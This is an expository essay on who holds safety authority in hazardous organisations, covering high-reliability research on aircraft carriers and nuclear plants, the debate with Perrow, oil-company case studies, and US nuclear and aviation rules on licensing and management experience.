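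A much larger effect would also be hard to detect. If former operators cut the risk tenfold, there would still be a 58% chance that neither group had an accident in ten years.

Researchers would need to observe about 70 accidents to have an 80% chance of detecting a halving of the risk at the usual 5% significance level. That would take around 45,000 plant-years in each group, or 900 years with 50 plants in each. In an industry with 400 plants, half led by former operators and half by managers, it would take more than two centuries. These figures assume that the two groups differ only in their directors and that the plants stay the same throughout.

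Hospitals record enough deaths to avoid this problem. In the English data that Janke and colleagues used, about 7% of patients admitted as emergencies with a heart attack died within 30 days. At that rate, a hospital that admits 400 such patients a year will record about 29 deaths, and 50 hospitals of that size will record about 1,450. With this many deaths, researchers can detect a modest difference in death rates within a few years, provided they can account for selection.

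Even if organisations led by former operators have fewer disasters, we would not expect anyone to have shown it statistically. The same applies if those led by professional managers are just as safe.

Counting leaks or unplanned shutdowns would provide more data, but these counts depend on what people report. A director who once worked in the control room may persuade operators to report small leaks that they used to wipe up without recording. The plant would then appear to be getting worse even though its managers were learning more about it. Researchers would do better to count events that staff cannot easily leave out of the records, such as automatic reactor shutdowns, although a shutdown may also show that the safety system is working.

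### What senior managers contribute to safety

Senior managers can affect safety whether or not they have operated the technology. *Safety Intelligence*, by Fruhen, Mearns and colleagues, cites two reviews that pooled earlier studies of workplace safety. In both, workers' views of how committed management was to safety were among the attitudes most closely related to an organisation's safety performance.

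To find out which personal qualities help a chief executive make an organisation safer, Fruhen and colleagues asked 76 safety directors and managers in European air traffic management to describe the ideal one. Most of them met their own chief executive daily. Social competence came up most often, in 16% of answers, and most of those were about being willing to listen. Safety knowledge was close behind at 15%. Interviews with nine senior managers also pointed to these two qualities in particular.

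Both findings are compatible with a chief executive who has never worked as an air traffic controller. A manager can learn to listen, and the knowledge respondents described included education as well as practical understanding. But the study records opinions about an ideal chief executive and has no data on accidents. Safety directors may also have their own reasons for wanting a chief executive who knows about safety and listens to them.

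In his doctoral thesis, *Identifying and enabling core management competencies and compliance factors*, Maher (2004) argues that training can teach managers the skills that prevent accidents. He derived ten core competencies, including foresight, vigilance and judgement, from reports by coroners and commissions of inquiry on five cases. He thought ordinary management courses generally did not teach these competencies, and he wanted regulators to make managers master them, with criminal penalties for senior people who proved incompetent.

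If Maher is right, a company could train a good manager to run a dangerous plant instead of finding someone who has operated one. His evidence cannot establish this, because all five cases ended badly and he could not check whether managers at safer organisations had more foresight. It is also easy to find a lack of foresight once everyone knows what happened. Researchers could test the idea by training managers at some plants and not at others, but they would again have too few accidents to compare. They could more easily test whether trained managers spot hazards in a simulated plant, though they would not know how much of the skill carried over to a real one.

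Focusing so much on the person at the top may also be a mistake. Janke and colleagues concluded that the health service should develop its middle managers instead of repeatedly replacing chief executives, citing research linking middle managers' abilities to better hospital results. In a chemical plant, middle managers include unit managers who may have come up through operations. Teaching them to manage budgets and staff would give the plant people with both operational and managerial knowledge, similar to the doctors Chile appointed who had studied management.

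## How do high-reliability organisations divide authority over risk?

Major accidents are too rare for anyone to tell from accident counts whether former operators or career managers run safer plants. In the mid-1980s, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, instead picked hazardous organisations that seemed to have very few accidents and observed who made the decisions there.

### How the Berkeley group chose and studied its cases

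The group's founders were Todd La Porte, a political scientist and former US Marine attack pilot; Gene Rochlin, a physicist by training; and Karlene Roberts, who studied behaviour in organisations. Bourrier (2011), in *The legacy of the theory of high reliability organizations*, recounts that they first studied the federal air traffic control system, the electricity operations of Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) in California, and two nuclear-powered aircraft carriers, the Carl Vinson and the Enterprise. They later added PG&E's nuclear plant at Diablo Canyon. They chose these organisations because they already thought them unusually reliable, and never meant to test a large sample to see which deserved the label.

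Three senior researchers followed the carriers for three years, going to sea for five to ten days at a time. One might work on the flight deck while another watched the bridge and a third was in the tower, learning how to launch and recover aircraft. When the pace of work allowed, they typed up their notes every few hours. Roberts recalls in *Advancing Organizational Reliability* that formal interviews and questionnaires were of little value, because researchers have to know the basics of a place before they know what to ask. But the group published few details of its methods, so outsiders can't easily check how it got from its notes to its conclusions.

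The researchers also studied only parts of organisations. On the carriers they concentrated on flight operations, one of a ship's many tasks. Reliability in one part of an organisation may not extend to the rest. PG&E ran one of the nuclear plants that Roberts's group had admired, but Roberts lists the explosion of the company's gas pipeline at San Bruno among recent failures of reliability.

### Authority in routine work, at high tempo and in emergencies

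In *Working in Practice But Not in Theory* (1991), La Porte and Paula Consolini described three patterns of authority that can exist in the same organisation. In routine work, people follow rank and written procedures. When the tempo rises, such as when traffic builds up over an airport, authority shifts to those with the skill for the task. In an emergency, people take up roles they were assigned and rehearsed beforehand.

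The carriers had the steepest formal hierarchy of the group's cases. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987, *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*) expected to find a ship run by orders and salutes. It often was, but not during flight operations. Officers from many units planned the next day's flying by arguing in person and over the phone, and a superior gave a direct order only in the rare cases when they got stuck. Each officer resisted demands that might endanger his own unit and asked for as much as he could from the others. The researchers thought rank helped this bargaining, because everyone's place was settled and officers gained little by undermining one another.

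On the flight deck, things can happen too fast for anyone to consult a superior, so even the lowest-ranking sailor must suspend flight operations at once if the circumstances call for it. Superiors may later review or criticise his judgement, but they do not punish him for being wrong, and often congratulate him publicly if he was right. Rochlin and colleagues describe this as an obligation as well as a right. The obligation matters because a sailor who only had permission to stop a launch could stay out of trouble by keeping quiet.

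Senior people keep watch when authority moves down. In the carrier's Combat Direction Center, where the crew directs the ship in combat, fairly junior officers nominally make the crucial decisions. But seniors watch them even in calm periods, and others follow events from elsewhere on the ship. Air traffic managers also keep a constant extra watch over controllers when traffic is heavy. Roberts calls this management by exception, in which managers leave operational decisions to the people close to the work and step in only when they see something about to go wrong.

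Later summaries tend to treat the high-tempo and emergency patterns as one. In Roberts's own summary, decisions move to experts in both. But in La Porte and Consolini's emergency pattern, people already know their roles. If fuel catches fire on a flight deck, the crew has no time to work out who knows most about fuel fires, and each person needs to know which hose to pick up. Experts contribute most to the response months earlier, when they write the drill and correct people's mistakes during practice.

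### How experienced are carrier crews?

The high turnover on the carriers is hard to reconcile with the idea that safety depends on long experience. Half of the officers left each year, and almost the whole crew changed every forty months or so. One senior officer described the deck crew as 20-year-olds, half of whom had never seen an aeroplane close up. Air traffic control and the electricity grid, by contrast, relied on long training and stable teams.

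Chief petty officers held much of the carriers' experience. They were senior enlisted sailors who often spent many years in one specialty and moved between similar ships. Officers commanded the chiefs and also had to learn the job from them. Most officers became good enough at a post to recognise a situation and act without working through every step, but the Navy then transferred them. Rochlin and colleagues reserve the word "expertise" for people such as veteran pilots and senior chiefs, who had practised a narrow range of skills for years.

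So the people with the most authority on a carrier were often not the ones who knew most about a task, and the sailors with the right to stop it might have known least. This can work because stopping a task takes less knowledge than running the deck. A new sailor doesn't need to know how to schedule forty landings to notice someone standing behind a jet engine and call a stop.

The high turnover had some advantages. Young officers arrived with new ideas and old chiefs argued for tradition, so the crew kept re-examining its procedures. The researchers thought a stable civilian workplace could more easily become complacent. But they also saw that turnover forced every ship to spend many weeks before each deployment rebuilding skills that an earlier crew had had.

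### From observation to advice

Roberts (2003), in *HRO Has Prominent History*, reports that her 1994 study of two military organisations, with Suzanne Stout and Jennifer Halpern, found that decisions moved down to the lowest level at which people could carry them out. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe, who wrote much of the later management literature on the subject, made "deference to expertise" one of five principles for any organisation that wants to be more reliable. Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind* quotes Weick's advice to let decision-making "migrate along with problems".

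Moving a decision down the hierarchy doesn't always move it to an expert. A deckhand who sees a loose spanner in the path of an aircraft should stop the launch, because he knows something his superiors don't. But if he finds a small crack in the catapult and the crew must decide whether it will last until port, he has no particular insight into how fast the crack will grow. The best person to ask may be an engineer who outranks him, or one who is ashore. A company that takes the research to mean "push decisions down" would handle cases like the spanner well, but would leave decisions like the one about the catapult to people who lack the expertise to make them.

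The Berkeley group did not set out to give advice. Bourrier quotes Rochlin as writing that the purpose of the work was not to make things work better. The group was willing to discuss its findings with managers and regulators, but left them to decide what to do. Over the years, others turned its list of characteristics into a set of minimum conditions for success. Companies now want to be called high-reliability organisations, and Roberts finds it disconcerting that the term has become a marketing label.

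Some of the advice also rests on evidence from much less dangerous workplaces. Carolyn Libuser's model of reliable management, which includes moving decisions to the person with the most expertise, came from a study of five commercial banks. A children's hospital in California used its ideas to revitalise an intensive care unit in 1989. The model may suit hospitals, but a study of banks cannot establish whether it prevents explosions.

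As with Hayes's study, the main weakness of the advice is that the researchers had few unreliable organisations for comparison. Roberts accepts that most researchers in the field still start by choosing organisations they think are, or should be, reliable.

### Nuclear outages and "reliability professionals"

Paul Schulman, a professor of public administration who joined the Berkeley group, worked on its study of Diablo Canyon. He regarded a scheduled outage, when a nuclear plant stops generating for refuelling and repairs, as one of the hardest things a plant goes through. Staff must fit hundreds of jobs into a tight schedule while limiting workers' exposure to radiation. They must also keep the reactor cool, so they cannot make the plant safe simply by switching everything off.

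Bourrier (1996), in *Organizing Maintenance Work At Two American Nuclear Power Plants*, examined outages in 1992 and 1993. At both plants, operations shift supervisors could accept or refuse any job on the equipment, based on what they knew about the plant's condition. They were also legally responsible for releasing equipment to the maintenance crews. They readily postponed jobs they thought were poorly prepared.

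This caused friction between maintenance crews and operators. The crews felt that they did most of the real work, on a very tight schedule, and deserved more help. Operators replied that the crews lacked the training to use their own discretion. A maintenance superintendent explained that his people came in each day to make changes, while the operators aimed to keep everything as it was.

The two plants dealt with the conflict differently. The first had a planning centre of almost a hundred people, who worked with both departments all year, wrote the clearances for each job and drew up a detailed schedule. The shift supervisor still had to authorise the work, but the planners had usually settled the disagreements by then, and Bourrier saw very little friction. The second plant had 37 planners, who left the two departments to negotiate face to face. Both departments found this difficult but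 thought it was the only way.

Bourrier had earlier studied a French plant that was different again. Its groups of workers had little in common, and technicians quietly filled gaps in the procedures themselves, yet it also had an impressive safety record. Nuclear plants seem able to perform well under several divisions of authority, so no single feature of Diablo Canyon or the carriers is likely to be essential. But three plants are too few to show which arrangement is safest.

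Schulman and Emery Roe later studied the California Independent System Operator, which manages most of the state's electricity grid. They used the term "reliability professionals" for control-room staff who reconcile the formal design of a system with its actual condition. A grid might be designed with four lines to carry power into a city, but the controller knows one is down for repair and another is close to its limit, and still has to keep the power on. This takes some engineering knowledge and a lot of operational experience. A senior manager might have neither, and a designer might never have seen the system in that state.

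The right to stop is less useful on a grid, because stopping it causes a blackout, which is the failure everyone wants to avoid. Schulman and Roe also distinguish between events that must never happen, such as a release of radiation, and those that will happen sometimes, such as power cuts, where the aim is to recover quickly. Controllers can reasonably have more room to improvise with the second kind, because a failed improvisation there leaves a city without power for an hour, while one at a reactor could be much worse.

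### Incompatible demands and hidden near misses

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Charles Perrow argued that some technologies need to be run in two incompatible ways. Operators need the freedom to investigate and try things when parts of a system interact in ways nobody predicted, but everyone needs to follow central instructions exactly when trouble spreads quickly from one part to the next, because there is no time to correct a mistake. A nuclear plant has both features, and Perrow did not think any organisation could be centralised and decentralised at once.

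The Berkeley group argues that an organisation can switch between central and delegated authority. The organisations it studied combined strong central control with accepted ways of delegating authority when time was short. This approach depends on people knowing when to switch. At Three Mile Island, the nuclear accident that prompted Perrow's theory, the problem began small and the operators misunderstood what was happening in the plant. People who have misread a situation may think it is routine and so fail to switch.

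The carriers and air traffic control are also doubtful tests of Perrow's claim. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, point out that engineers designed both with plenty of slack. Controllers keep aircraft well apart, which gives them time to correct mistakes, and a carrier can usually delay a landing or divert the aircraft. If these systems never had the features that worried Perrow, their good records can't show that an organisation can cope with them.

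Scott Sagan, who studied the safety of American nuclear weapons, took Perrow's side. Although there had been no accidental nuclear detonation, he found a series of alarming near misses. As Leveson and colleagues observe, a reader can take these episodes as proof of luck or of strong defences. To decide between the two, we would need to know how close each episode came to disaster, and people disagree about that.

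The carriers' records had a similar gap, because crews did not have to report errors that someone caught in time. When an aircraft lands, it catches a cable, and the crew must set four engines for its weight and speed. Up to a dozen people may listen for errors in the settings. After 250,000 landings and about a million settings, the Enterprise's records showed no error that had led to the loss of an aircraft. But nobody could tell from those records how often the ship had relied on the last listener to catch an error.

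Rochlin and colleagues estimated, partly from the memories of experienced chiefs, that serious, uncorrected errors occurred across the fleet about once in a million settings. Even at three times that rate, a ship would have a 5% chance of completing a million settings without such an error.

Perrow also suspected that the Berkeley researchers had spent so long with their subjects that they had "gone native". Bourrier replies that this closeness was the point of the method, because someone who reads documents after an accident never sees the adjustments that people make on an ordinary day. The researchers admired the Navy and thanked it as their "gracious host", but their article also reports that one carrier put to sea with an undertrained crew, which observers who had lost their independence might have left out. La Porte denied that the two theories were rivals and thought his group's research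 could be seen as a follow-up to Perrow's.

### When a safe local decision endangers the whole system

Leveson's main objection is that front-line staff may not know the whole system, and it applies even if the Berkeley researchers observed everything accurately. A sailor on a carrier can abort a landing but cannot order one that others think unsafe, so he can only move the system towards a safe state. Because the aircraft then flies round again over an almost empty sea, he does not need to know what is happening elsewhere to make that decision.

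Flying round again is not always safe at a busy airport. Leveson and colleagues mention near misses in which a pilot abandoned a landing and came too close to an aircraft taking off on a crossing runway. Suppose a pilot sees a vehicle near the runway and correctly judges that landing would carry a 1 in 1,000 chance of a collision. If flying round again carries a 1 in 100,000 chance, it is a hundred times safer. But if another aircraft is taking off across the pilot's path, the chance might be 1 in 500, twice the risk of landing. The pilot can see the vehicle but may have no way of knowing about the other aircraft.

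Leveson and colleagues would leave the decision with the pilot but change the landing and take-off procedures, or even the runways, so that the pilot's choice is safe whatever is happening elsewhere. Someone who understands how the whole airport operates has to make these changes in advance. Similarly, the right to shut down a unit is much more useful to the supervisor with the doubtful pressure gauge if engineers have already checked that a shutdown will not overload the next unit.

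Leveson and colleagues note that operators have sometimes prevented accidents by ignoring unsafe procedures, but have often caused them by ignoring safe ones. Usually only hindsight shows whether ignoring the procedure was right. The researchers therefore want people who know the whole system to set emergency procedures, and operators to be trained in them. This approach is close to La Porte and Consolini's emergency pattern.

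They add that reliability and safety are different. A chemical plant may produce chemicals without interruption while poisoning its neighbours, and a plant that never opens is perfectly safe but produces nothing. In 2001, according to Roberts, BP drew on high-reliability research for a programme to improve the "availability" of its refineries, which normally means the share of time they can run. Managers could raise that figure by postponing maintenance shutdowns, which might make the refineries more dangerous.

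Most companies also lack a carrier's freedom to put safety first. The Berkeley group observed the ships in peacetime, when a captain could cancel flying in bad weather without serious consequences. In a war, the captain would have to weigh the risk to the pilots against the needs of a battle. An oil company is between these two cases, because stopping work doesn't expose it to attack but does lose it money every hour.

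### The case for central control in oil and gas

The evidence for central control is strongest for slower decisions. *How do organizational structures impact operational safety?*, by Monteiro, Hopkins and Frutuoso e Melo, draws on fieldwork in 2016 and 2017 at an oil and gas company that left most safety decisions to its local units. Safety experts at the head office mainly advised. Local safety managers reported to the head of their unit, who was also responsible for production and costs.

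Two of the company's production facilities each lost a backup pump from a safety system. The first had two pumps and needed one, and the second had three and needed two. The first facility treated the loss as a change in risk, analysed it and paid for an expensive temporary replacement. Staff at the second filled in the forms, decided that nothing had really changed and carried on for almost two months with no extra precautions. The regulator found out during an inspection and shut the second facility down until its staff repaired the pump or assessed the risk properly.

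Monteiro and colleagues did not calculate which facility was in more danger, but a rough estimate is possible. If each pump has a 2% chance of failing when needed, independently of the others, then with all the pumps available the system had a 0.04% chance of failing at the first facility and about 0.12% at the second. With one pump missing, the chance rose to 2% at the first and almost 4% at the second, where both remaining pumps had to work. On these figures, the facility that took no precautions was more dangerous both before and after the pump broke.

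In another case, the company's engineers had written a technical standard that required gas to be separated from the fluid coming out of a well during a certain operation, and contractors would burn the gas in a flare. One local unit did not have enough flares. Instead of renting more, it did its own risk assessment of releasing the gas unburnt into the air. The senior engineers who had written the standard had no say over whether the unit could depart from it. The case ended in an accident that severely injured two operators.

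Staff in the local units also "shopped around" for advice. If an expert in one department objected to a plan, staff asked an expert in another. The experts had to meet informally to avoid contradicting each other. Deferring to expertise doesn't help much if the person who wants to go ahead with a plan can choose which expert to ask.

Monteiro and colleagues say safety specialists should answer to head office and be able to intervene in local decisions. After the Macondo blowout in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, BP placed such specialists in its operating units but had them report through a separate line to the top of the company. This arrangement gives the specialists daily contact with the plant without making their careers depend on its production figures. The US nuclear navy also keeps its technical authority separate from the people responsible for schedules.

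The evidence comes from one company, and the researchers went there to illustrate an idea they already held. They accept that decentralised companies can be safe, and that senior managers may become overloaded and slow if every decision goes to the top. They also have no comparison with a similar centralised company, where staff might have waited months for head office to approve a pump.

The findings of Monteiro and colleagues conflict with the carrier research less than they seem to. They address decisions that need planning and investment, not ones that people must make in seconds. In the company they studied, decentralisation gave authority to local managers, who had production targets to meet, and did not necessarily give operators more say than they would have in a centralised company. A company could let any worker stop a job and still require a central engineer's agreement before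 a manager waives a safety standard, since both rules make it easier to refuse a risk.

### Do people use their right to stop work?

Rochlin and colleagues describe the sailor's duty to suspend a launch but do not say how often anyone did so. A count would be useful but hard to interpret. If workers at a refinery never stop a job in five years, the refinery may be very well run, or the workers may be afraid of their supervisor. To tell which, researchers would need to know how often workers carried on with jobs they had doubts about.

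The best field evidence here comes from Bourrier, who found that supervisors at the two nuclear plants did postpone work. This is unsurprising, since the law made them responsible for the equipment and no job could start until they signed a form, so they did not have to interrupt anyone. The consequences of a delay also fell mostly on the maintenance foreman, whose managers might ask why expensive, highly trained workers were idle.

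A junior worker who wants to stop a job usually has to do it while the work is under way and the supervisor is watching, knowing that their own crew will have to make up the time. The Navy's rule removes the formal penalty for stopping, but a company that copies the rule can't be sure that colleagues won't show annoyance when someone uses it.

Respect for an expert can discourage people from speaking up as much as fear of punishment can. Roberts gives the example of the USS Greeneville, a submarine that hit a Japanese fishing vessel. The sonar operator and a control technician did not question their commanding officer's actions, although their job descriptions required them to. In her view, the submarine's culture of reliability broke down within hours. The commander had both rank and experience, so a rule of deferring to expertise would probably have made his crew even less likely to question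 him.

Adding more people to watch does not solve this problem if they all defer to the same person. Suppose twelve people monitor an operation and each independently misses half of all errors. The chance that an error goes unreported is 1 in 4,096. But if everybody keeps quiet on one occasion in a hundred because a respected senior officer seems satisfied, that chance rises to just over 1%, about forty times as high.

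Airlines have tried to make it easier to challenge an expert. After a fatal United Airlines crash at Portland in 1978, they began to train crews in communication and reducing differences of status. Some also give junior crew a set phrase, "Captain, you must listen!", to use before a warning of extreme danger. This helps because the junior pilot does not have to find a polite way to tell the captain he is wrong, and the captain has learned in training what the phrase means.

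Any sailor on an aircraft carrier's deck could suspend a launch, but sailors had no similar way to stop some slower decisions. The Navy cut two weeks from one ship's training to save money, so its crew had to finish learning during a demanding exercise in mid-ocean, with visibly higher risks to people and equipment. Suspending launches during that exercise would not have given the crew the practice it had missed. Rochlin and colleagues describe the Navy as a "can-do" organisation that is reluctant to admit it is not ready.

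## Which industries require the people in charge to know the technology at first hand?

Most companies can decide for themselves how to divide authority between operators and managers, but in nuclear power and commercial aviation, American law reserves certain jobs for people who have shown that they can run a reactor or who have flown an airliner as captain. Some of those jobs carry authority over other staff, though neither industry's rules require such experience all the way to the top of the company.

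### The licence to direct a reactor crew

The US Code of Federal Regulations allows only licensed operators and supervised trainees to work the controls of a nuclear power reactor. An operator's licence allows someone to work the controls, and a senior operator's licence also allows them to direct other operators. The company must appoint senior licence holders to direct its operators, so a manager from a coal plant can't supervise a reactor crew without first qualifying to do the crew's work.

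*Operators' Licenses*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires new applicants to have made at least five significant adjustments to the controls that affect the reactor's power or its reactivity (how readily the chain reaction speeds up or dies away). They can do this at the plant or on a simulator that copies it. They then take a written examination and an operating test, which includes a walk through the plant. Someone who fails can apply again after two months. The wait is six months after a second failure and two years after each later one.

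The operators' examination draws on 14 topics, including reactor theory, heat transfer, emergency systems and how safety systems fail. Senior operators can also face questions on seven more, such as the reasons for the plant's operating limits and how to choose the right procedure in an emergency. In the operating test, applicants may have to interpret alarms, control the cooling systems, or show that they know when to activate the emergency plan. The licensing tests therefore cover a good deal of engineering expertise as well as operational experience. They also cover teamwork in the control room, but not budgeting or running a department.

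Either the company or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates the industry, may write and mark the written examination. If the company writes it, the NRC must approve the questions. This check is useful because a company short of operators has a reason to prefer an easy examination.

Simulators partly make up for the fact that most people never face a disaster in their careers. A crew can practise a loss of cooling many times and see at once whether its response worked. Kahneman and Klein thought real expertise needs this kind of quick feedback. However, the rules require a simulator to respond correctly only to the conditions its designers built it to handle. A crew could become very good at the accidents engineers have imagined and gain little practice with others. It might also become overconfident, because everything it had seen on the simulator had a matching procedure.

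A senior licence lasts six years and applies only to the plant named on it. It ends early if the holder leaves the company or the company decides the holder no longer needs it. To keep it active, the holder must work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five twelve-hour shifts every three months, about a ninth of full-time hours. Anyone who falls short must spend at least 40 hours on shift under supervision, including a complete tour of the plant, before directing operators again. All licence holders take an operating test every year and repeat the written examination as part of a training programme that lasts up to two years.

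These rules require people to keep their operational experience current. A shift supervisor who becomes plant director and stops working shifts will soon no longer be allowed to direct the crew, however good he or she was at it. This fits Schein's view that what managers notice depends a good deal on their current job. Experience from another plant is not enough by itself. The NRC may excuse an applicant who has extensive recent experience at a comparable plant from the examination and test, but only if the applicant has also learned the new plant's procedures.

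### Who must be in the control room?

A site with a single reactor needs at least two senior operators and two operators on each shift while the reactor is running. One senior operator must be in the control room at all times, and another licensed person must be at the controls. When staff load or move fuel in the reactor, a senior operator must supervise them directly and have no other duties.

The company could not save much money by cutting the crew. A week has 168 hours, so covering one position around the clock takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each. Covering all four takes about 17 licensed people, before allowing for holidays, illness and training. Even an executive who has never seen a control room has to employ them. The rule reduces the harm an executive's ignorance could do, but it doesn't require the executive to learn anything about reactors.

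Nobody may operate equipment outside the controls that can affect the reactor's power without the knowledge and consent of a licensed person at the controls. For example, a maintenance manager may want to test a valve that sends cold water towards the reactor. If the test could change the power level, the manager needs the operator's consent, even though the operator may be several grades lower. Even if the manager knows more about the valve, the operator knows what the reactor is doing at that moment.

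This rule gives stronger protection than a general right to stop work because the job cannot begin until the operator agrees, as with the shift supervisors Bourrier watched. The operator might still agree too readily if the manager is impatient, so the rule works best where refusing is normal.

### Who may break the rules in an emergency?

Even well-written operating limits can be wrong for an unforeseen emergency. The Code of Federal Regulations therefore lets a nuclear company take reasonable action that breaks a condition of its licence if the action is needed immediately to protect public health and safety and there is no obvious way to give equivalent protection within the rules. At a minimum, a licensed senior operator must approve the action beforehand.

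Suppose a plant's licence requires a water line to stay closed while the reactor is running. During an accident, every other source of cooling fails, and opening the line is the only quick way to keep the fuel covered. The senior operator can approve opening it without calling head office or the NRC. If another pump could do the same job within the rules, the crew should use that instead.

The law therefore gives an experienced operator the power to act when nobody more senior is there. The NRC's *Clarified Requirements When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* (2008), a draft issued for comment, said that the senior operator was only the lowest-ranking person who could approve such an action. If a more senior manager was available, the decision would pass to that manager, who would not need a senior operator's licence or a senior operator's agreement.

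The NRC said it had held this position since adopting the rule in 1983. Some people in the industry had doubted it because a template for security plans, which NRC staff approved in 2004, required the highest-ranking official, such as the emergency director, to get a licensed senior operator's approval. The NRC replied that companies could require both people to agree, but the law did not oblige them to.

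There is a reasonable case for letting the senior manager decide. An emergency director may know that an evacuation has started or that the reactor next door is also in trouble, while the control-room crew may know only about its own reactor. Two people with equal authority could also lose minutes arguing. But the manager may not understand what the proposed action would do to the reactor, which is especially dangerous in an emergency.

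Requiring both to agree would prevent some mistakes and cause others. Suppose the manager and the senior operator each judge such proposals correctly 90% of the time. Each wrongly rejects 10% of the actions that are needed and wrongly approves 10% of those that would do harm. If they make their mistakes independently and both must agree, then

harmful actions approved = 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%,

needed actions rejected = 1 − (0.9 × 0.9) = 19%.

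If needed and harmful proposals are equally common, the overall error rate is 10%, the same as when one person decides alone. Whether a second approval helps therefore depends on which mistake is worse. When fuel is about to overheat, rejecting a needed action could be disastrous, and waiting for a second approval adds to the danger. Wrongly refusing a request to waive a safety standard next month usually causes a delay at worst, so requiring two people to agree makes much more sense there.

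These figures are also based on the assumption that the manager is as good a judge as the senior operator. If the manager is right only 70% of the time and the operator 90%, passing the decision to the manager triples the error rate. The manager would do better to leave the decision with the operator and pass on whatever the crew doesn't know. The NRC's draft doesn't prevent this, but it leaves the choice to the manager.

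An unlicensed manager who makes the decision would normally still need licensed staff to carry it out at the controls. Those staff could object at that point, but this is a poor substitute for consulting them first. A company that wants its operators' views to count in an emergency would be wise to write that into its own procedures.

A separate exception applies in a national security emergency, which only Congress or the president can declare. A company may then depart from its licence to meet objectives set by the national command authority and passed on by the NRC. The requirement for a senior operator's approval does not mention this exception. Elected leaders may be the right people to decide whether a city's electricity is worth an added nuclear risk, but they would still need someone at the plant to tell them how large the risk is.

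### What airline managers must have done

In aviation, the experience requirements apply to more senior managers. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Management personnel required for operations conducted under part 121 of this chapter* lists full-time posts that an airline must fill, including a director of safety and a director of operations. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets detailed qualifications for four posts, which are as follows for an airline that flies large aircraft.

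| Post | Certificate | Hands-on experience | Supervisory or managerial experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director of operations | Airline transport pilot | 3 years as captain of large aircraft | 3 of the last 6 years, with control over flight operations |
| Chief pilot | Airline transport pilot | 3 years as captain | None specified |
| Director of maintenance | Mechanic | 3 of the last 6 years maintaining or repairing aircraft, and 1 year responsible for returning them to service | 1 year |
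| Chief inspector | Mechanic, held for 3 years | 3 years in maintenance, including 1 as an inspector | 1 year |

The FAA requires an airline's director of operations to have experience both as a captain and as a manager. This combination is similar to that of the Chilean doctors who had also studied management.

Someone becoming director of operations for the first time must have experience as a captain within the past six years. A captain who stopped flying in 2017 and has been a full-time manager since would not qualify in 2026, even after twenty years in the cockpit. Someone who has held the post before can rely on older flying experience. Unlike a nuclear senior operator, the director of operations does not have to keep doing the job to stay qualified for the post.

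This difference makes sense if the two jobs use experience differently. A senior operator may have to direct a crew through an emergency at any time, and being out of practice could be dangerous. A director of operations mostly needs to know whether a schedule leaves crews too tired or a new procedure will work in a busy cockpit. That knowledge probably lasts longer, though it also goes out of date as aircraft and airports change.

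First-hand experience has to be in the relevant work, as the maintenance posts show. A captain with 15,000 hours of flying may know very little about cracks in a wing, so the FAA does not count that experience towards the director of maintenance's job. It requires a mechanic's certificate and experience working on the same category and class of aircraft as the airline uses.

The FAA lists detailed qualifications for the other management posts but not for the director of safety. The director must still be "qualified through training, experience, and expertise" and must understand the safety standards and regulations relevant to the job. The same general test applies to anyone in a position to control the airline's flight operations, which could include a chief executive who intervenes in them. The test sets no minimum amount of experience and does not require any of it to come from flying.

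An airline may have good reasons to choose a director of safety who has never been a pilot. An accident investigator or someone who is good at finding patterns in incident reports might suit the job, and a former captain might be too ready to excuse other captains. However, a director without operational experience could find it harder to persuade pilots to listen and to tell when a tidy explanation of an incident is wrong.

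Airlines can ask the FAA to accept someone who lacks the required experience. The FAA can agree only if, after considering the airline's size and scope, it finds that the person has comparable experience and can do the job effectively. It can withdraw its permission at any time.

The law is more flexible for some smaller operators. *Management personnel*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, allows a director of operations who holds the airline transport pilot certificate to qualify with three years in a managerial position with control over flight operations. The director has trained as a pilot but need not have spent three years as a captain. This may be the only practical way to fill the job at a company with four aircraft, but a small company also has fewer people who can correct a director's mistakes.

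### Do the experience rules prevent accidents?

Researchers can't easily test whether these rules prevent accidents, because every airline or power reactor the rules cover has to follow them. They can't compare airlines whose directors of operations have been captains with similar airlines whose directors have never flown. They could study the directors the FAA accepted under its exception, but those people would be few, and the FAA would have chosen them for their other strengths.

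The smaller operators allow a better comparison because some of their directors may qualify through management and others through flying. Selection could still distort the result, for example if companies with difficult routes prefer to hire experienced captains.

Comparing safety before and after a rule took effect would not help much either. Nuclear companies had to meet the present minimum crew sizes from January 1984. If reactors became safer after that, better crews may have contributed, but so could new equipment, training and procedures.

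For now, the argument for the rules depends on how plausible they are. A minimum standard protects passengers from an airline that badly misjudges whom to hire, as airlines under financial pressure may be the most likely to do. But it also leaves fewer candidates. If ten people meet the FAA's conditions and a hundred would otherwise be available, the best manager among the hundred may well be better than the best among the ten. This disadvantage is probably small for a director of operations at a large airline, which employs many captains and can train some of them to manage. It would be larger for a new technology that few people had ever operated.

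### Who decides whether a flight is safe?

Before an airline flight leaves, the captain, or pilot in command, and the aircraft dispatcher must agree that it is safe. The dispatcher helps to plan the flight and follows its progress from the ground. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Responsibility for dispatch release* allows them to sign the document that releases the flight only if both believe it can be made safely, so either can prevent it from leaving.

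An airline captain and a dispatcher are useful checks on each other because they know different things. The captain may be worried about a tired crew or an odd engine noise, and the dispatcher may have just heard of bad weather near the destination. If they relied on the same wrong forecast, though, both could confidently sign the dispatch release. The second signature protects passengers only to the extent that the two people have different information or think about it differently.

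Wrongly refusing a departure usually results in a late or cancelled flight. It is therefore reasonable to let two people block a departure but only one approve a sudden change of course, since an aircraft in the air cannot wait for them to settle an argument.

*Responsibility for operational control* (2014), in the Code of Federal Regulations, changes the division of responsibility after departure. The dispatcher must follow the flight, pass on safety information, and cancel or replan the flight if the dispatcher or the captain thinks it can't continue safely. But the captain commands the aircraft, is responsible for the safety of everyone aboard, and has authority over the crew "without limitation", even where the captain is not qualified to do a crew member's job.

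A captain and dispatcher might disagree about an emergency in flight. The FAA (2010) addressed this in a letter answering a question about dispatchers' powers. A dispatcher who learns of an emergency must tell the captain, find out what the captain has decided, and record the decision. The dispatcher cannot declare an emergency against the captain's judgement, but can declare one and take whatever action seems necessary if it is impossible to reach the captain.

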